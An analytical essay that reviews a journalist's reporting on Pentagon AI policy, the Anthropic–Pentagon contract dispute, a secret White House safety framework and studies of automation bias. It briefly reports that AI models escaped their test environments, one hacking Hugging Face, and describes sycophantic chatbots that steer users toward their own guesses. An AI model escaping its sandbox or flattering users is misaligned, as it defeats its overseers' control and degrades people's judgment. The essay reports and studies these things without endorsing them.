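Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for the contract language, gave the Pentagon's reply in February. In Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026), Tucker reports that Michael told investors the ethics principles are still in force. Michael reasoned that the Pentagon is a hierarchy, so when a secretary has approved written guidance, "people follow them. So that's not an issue."

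That is good evidence that nobody had formally cancelled the principles, since Michael would know, but much weaker evidence that staff follow them. He offered no audit or example of a project that the Pentagon had changed because of them. Hegseth's strategy is also guidance from a secretary, and it is more recent, so staff who obey the hierarchy could give the principles less weight.

### The dispute with Anthropic

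The new contract language led to a public fight with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "without a lot of specificity", as Michael put it. By February 2026 he was describing Anthropic as the only one of the four still refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Tucker's Defense One article *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department wanted to do neither and sought only the right to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". That assurance offers limited comfort because, as Tucker points out,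 Congress has passed no limits on autonomous weapons.

Both sides based their arguments on AI's unpredictability. Michael feared that Claude might stop working in the middle of a mission because of a restriction Anthropic had built in. Anthropic's executives said they needed limits because they couldn't guarantee that a model would behave safely in lethal operations without meaningful human supervision. These worries are compatible, since a model can be too unreliable to trust with a weapon and also dangerous to lose halfway through an operation. Tucker also notes that Anthropic had just weakened its own safety policy, which many people saw as abandoning its core promise, so he doesn't treat the company simply as the ethical party.

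Tucker's main news was that the Pentagon depended on Claude, the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on its classified networks. Unnamed sources told him that regaining such a tool could take three months or longer, and that fully replacing it might take twelve months or more. Staff would have to rearrange data feeds, change how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and test the new models. The sources were "familiar with the fight", so some may have worked for Anthropic, which stood to benefit if Claude looked hard to replace.

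Other outlets' reporting supports the basic claim. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), although the official had a strong incentive to understate the disruption. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Claude was still in use that March, after Trump had ordered agencies to drop it within about seven months, by the end of September. A defence official was more optimistic, telling Tucker that more frontier models would be widely available on GenAI.mil before summer, but that forecast was wrong for ChatGPT and Grok.

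Defense One's later article *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* is mostly about how AI affects users' judgment, but it also contains the most revealing claims about practice. An Anthropic official told Tucker the company's chief worry was that it had never validated Claude for compiling lists of targets. The company also couldn't see how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them for the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* cites Wall Street Journal reports that the military used Claude in the raid through a contract with the data company Palantir.

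An Anthropic official can establish what Anthropic had tested and knew, but not that the military used Claude to build target lists, and Tucker doesn't say that it did. If the worry is accurate, it creates a problem under the "reliable" principle, which calls for testing within well-defined uses. The Pentagon could have done its own tests, but it seems to have had trouble even tracking use. Tucker wrote in February that it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools. Amodei's two limits wouldn't have solved the problem, because a person can approve every target on a list that Claude drew up badly.

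By May the Pentagon had reduced its dependence on one company. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports deals with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Michael said the deals support "all lawful use cases".

Courts have ruled both for and against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had received before. A judge put the government's measures on hold in late March, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court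 to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

### Safety measures the White House didn't publish

In August Tucker turned to rules that the public couldn't read. The full headline of *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) calls the safety measures "secret". According to the summary, lawmakers are attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies pitch ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing".

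The background was a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the meeting followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the voluntary framework, companies would give the government access to models at least 30 days before release, reportedly only those with the most advanced hacking abilities.

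Officials briefed the companies but withheld the text, as Forlini (2026) also reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules can't regulate such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

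Secrecy also makes a reporter's job harder. Tucker could compare Hegseth's strategy with the published ethics principles, and anyone can check his reading against the directive. Reporters covering the White House framework had to depend on officials and on companies that wanted government contracts. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

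## Tests and studies: whether the systems work and whether users judge them well

Officials and insiders can describe how the Pentagon buys AI and what rules it sets, but it usually takes a test to show whether the AI works or whether people use it sensibly. Tucker has reported on both kinds of test, and his strongest opinion on military AI is based on tests of whether people use it sensibly.

### A target-recognition test from 2021

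In December 2021 Tucker reported on an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. His source was Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. When it received data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent".

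This kind of failure is called brittleness. A brittle system works under the conditions it was trained on and fails when they change. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Tucker that brittleness comes from training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. A driverless car company can film more pedestrians, but the Pentagon can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so researchers increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

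Simpson was more worried that the program had put its confidence at 90 per cent while being right about 25 per cent of the time. It was badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not match how often it was right. An analyst who trusted the confidence figure would expect about 10 errors in 100 identifications and get about 75. A program that was just as inaccurate but reported 25 per cent confidence would be much less dangerous, because the analyst would know to check everything or switch it off.

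All of this rests on one general's remarks. Tucker doesn't report how many images the Air Force used or what counted as a right answer, which matters because missing a real missile is a different mistake from reporting one that isn't there. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so readers can't tell from the article which change caused the failure. Still, Simpson was describing a failure in his own service's work, which makes him more believable than Esper was on Chinese drones.

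Tucker gives his own view in the first sentence: the Pentagon has "got to solve" brittleness if it is going to rely on AI. He also treats the result as a reminder that enemies could fool such systems with false data. That is plausible, but nobody in this test was trying to fool the program. The headline leaves out that the program was experimental and that the 25 per cent figure applied only after the conditions changed.

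The story soon reached a wider audience through Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021). One reader suggested the program may have been right that the new images didn't match the single, slanted missile it had learned to find. Another proposed a more sober headline about "90% false positives", mistaking the program's confidence for its error rate.

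### What later tests found

The test is now five years old, so its 25 per cent is not a good measure of today's systems. Damchik, the Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved worth using, although he gave no error rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that twenty people in an Army unit using the Maven analysis system performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but it doesn't show how well the system works with an unfamiliar sensor or angle.

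An Air Force experiment in 2025 provides more evidence about errors, though it tested planning and not target recognition. Human staff and AI tools had to plan how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude gave the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

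Claude didn't say how many plans failed, so the 400 figure can't be converted into a rate for usable plans. Checking time matters too. If an expert took five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write their own three. Claude expected the tools to improve, since the developers had only two weeks to build them. An earlier experiment that summer had reportedly produced a sevenfold speed-up with no more mistakes than humans made. Claude said that for the foreseeable future people would still have to check that the plans were viable.

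### Tucker's argument about human judgment

Tucker wrote about the people who check AI output in a March 2026 article for Defense One. He argued that the debate about lethal autonomy "obscures a deeper danger", that commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction. He also wrote that there is "scant evidence" of the Pentagon trying to keep its users' judgment sharp. He makes both claims in his own voice.

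Tucker's interviews give some reasons to worry. A former senior military official told him that about two weeks into any conflict, commanders have worked through their prepared targets and start demanding more, which increases the pressure to use AI. Anthropic's concern about target lists is another reason. But for evidence that AI worsens people's judgment, Tucker relies mainly on three academic papers, none of which studied soldiers.

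The most relevant study is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton business school. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People are tempted to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a version of ChatGPT for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others.

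In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

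Tucker's summary goes further than these results. He writes that people rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", but nobody told the participants which of the AI's answers were wrong. The third experiment came closest. Some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had got it right, so they could see that the chatbot was sometimes wrong. They rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payments or feedback, but still accepted more than half. Tucker also writes that users spend "less and less time" checking results, but each participant took part only once, and the researchers leave the effects of repeated use to future work.

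He also leaves out how much the chatbot helped. If its answers were right half the time, the figures from the first experiment average out at about 51 per cent correct, slightly better than people managed alone. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. People without the chatbot rated their confidence at 65 out of 100 on average, about 20 points above their actual score. People with it rated their confidence at 77, about 26 points above their score.

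The second paper, from Princeton, is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, first worked out what would happen to a perfectly rational person. This person sees some initial data, d0, and settles on a hypothesis, h*. An unbiased source would then supply a new example, d1, drawn from the real world. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies one that fits h*, and the person mistakes it for independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses people might have chosen and the examples they might receive, their belief in any hypothesis h ends up where it started:

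E[p(h | d0, d1)] = p(h | d0)

People as a group get no closer to the truth, but each person keeps seeing examples that fit h* and becomes more certain of it.

They then tested this on 557 people recruited online, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the true rule, while 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong. Only 5.9 per cent of those using an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points in the first group and fell by 56.8 in the second.

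Tucker quotes the paper's main finding accurately. But he attributes the effect to "the way LLMs speak to users", while the researchers attribute it to the examples the chatbot chooses. When they told a chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule, so flattery by itself didn't make users do worse than they did with the ordinary version. This matters for the military because a chatbot with a dry, professional tone could still have the same effect. An analyst who asks for signs that a convoy is carrying missiles might get a list of real signs, all consistent with missiles, and no mention of the ones that suggest farm equipment.

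The task was a five-minute number puzzle, which the researchers describe as abstract and low-stakes. The fivefold difference also depends on the comparison with random examples. When the researchers told the chatbot to challenge people's guesses, only 14.1 per cent found the rule.

The third paper argues that large language models make people write and think alike. Tucker describes it as an Air Force Research Laboratory paper in *Cell*. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes it as an opinion paper by researchers at the University of Southern California. It appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which has the same publisher as *Cell*, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund it. Tucker identifies Morteza Dehghani, whom he interviewed, as a professor at the university who helped write the paper. Even so, a reader could easily think that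 the Air Force's own scientists had tested AI and found a problem.

An earlier version of *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews other researchers' studies and has no experiment or sample of its own. In one study, people using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but the ideas were more alike. In another, Indian participants who used AI to help them write about topics such as food produced essays closer to those of Americans. Tucker's most directly military point, that AI may discourage experienced analysts from using their intuition, comes from an email Dehghani sent him. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but the review doesn't cite any study of intelligence analysts.

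Dehghani also told Tucker that AI "washes away signals about who the author is". Sourati and other colleagues have since published some support for this. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three older models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, while mostly preserving the meaning. It also made computer models six percentage points less accurate at identifying the writers' personal characteristics, such as personality and age. That is a fairly small loss, and the study didn't measure whether a source is reliable, which would matter more to an intelligence analyst.

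### Whether trained staff do better

Military training may not prevent these mistakes, because trained professionals can also have automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research on highly trained flight crews, who often followed automated cues that were wrong and discussed the decision less than crews who had only a paper checklist. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who used AI during endoscopies, which found that repeatedly relying on AI can make them worse at spotting problems without it. That study is better evidence for Tucker's claim that using AI erodes people's skills than any of the experiments in his three papers.

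But the largest military study here, *Black Box Warfare*, found the opposite problem. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. They found strong evidence that personnel rejected the machine's advice in favour of their own judgment (algorithm aversion), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

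In May 2026, Tucker reported on an American study in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The study, by Kahn and colleagues, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer.

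The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages seem low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when the AI was wrong. Neither pair of figures is directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8 per cent, because everyone in this study had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may itself be a useful safeguard.

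Cadets and the public were about equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers seem to have included every easier round with AI advice, which would give about the 516 rounds they counted for the cadets. If so, they counted people who had already answered correctly, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, as rejecting its advice.

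The survey also asked about attitudes. The results are net figures, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| Its dangers are worrying | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

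Tucker reports the first two rows as plain percentages of people, which slightly understates how many agreed. He also refers to a "mistaken chatbot", although the study involved no chatbot. He writes that cadets paid attention to the tool's "own confidence indicators", but it was the researchers who told participants whether the system or analyst had been tested extensively or was still in training. Cadets sensibly changed their answers almost twice as often when told that it had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

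The bigger problem is the claim, in the headline and the article, that cadets "can be trained" to judge AI better. The researchers didn't measure cadets before and after a course or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and they write that they can't definitively prove training was the cause. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public sample dates from 2022 and covers nine countries.

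The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Skill may explain part of the difference in automation bias, since someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Tucker that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

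Even with these limits, the study weakens Tucker's March argument, which used results from the general public to warn about the military. The military group in this study made fewer than half as many of the relevant mistakes. The West Point and Israeli results also suggest that people can judge AI badly by trusting it too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

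### Whether bad judgment is worse than killer robots

Other analysts share Tucker's emphasis. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a "myth" that the main risks of military AI come from the technology itself or from making it more autonomous. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue more narrowly that systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets are a neglected risk. The military already uses them in lethal decisions, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover them. Their argument seems a stronger basis for Tucker's concern than his three papers, because it depends on what the military is doing now rather than on how well students and online volunteers solve puzzles.

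The case for worrying more about autonomous weapons is that no person is there to catch their mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants rejected about a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers even with nothing at stake. If a program like the one Simpson described controlled a weapon that chose its own targets, no one would review its 75 errors before it fired. Errors could also multiply, because a thousand drones with the same software could all misread the same unfamiliar scene at once, whereas different analysts make different mistakes.

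But more than half of the Pentagon's staff have already used its chatbot portal, while autonomous weapons are still uncommon, so many small errors of judgment could do more total harm than a few terrible malfunctions. Tucker doesn't estimate how often either happens or how much damage it does, so his article shows that bad judgment is a serious danger, but not that it is a greater one than malfunction.

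The two dangers also overlap. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to judge where it is safe to use, perhaps with an AI system's help, and could misjudge by trusting the system too much. Diplomats have noticed this. Kahn and colleagues point out that a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons included a similar measure in its draft text of May 2025, ten months before Tucker wrote that the debate about autonomy was obscuring the problem.
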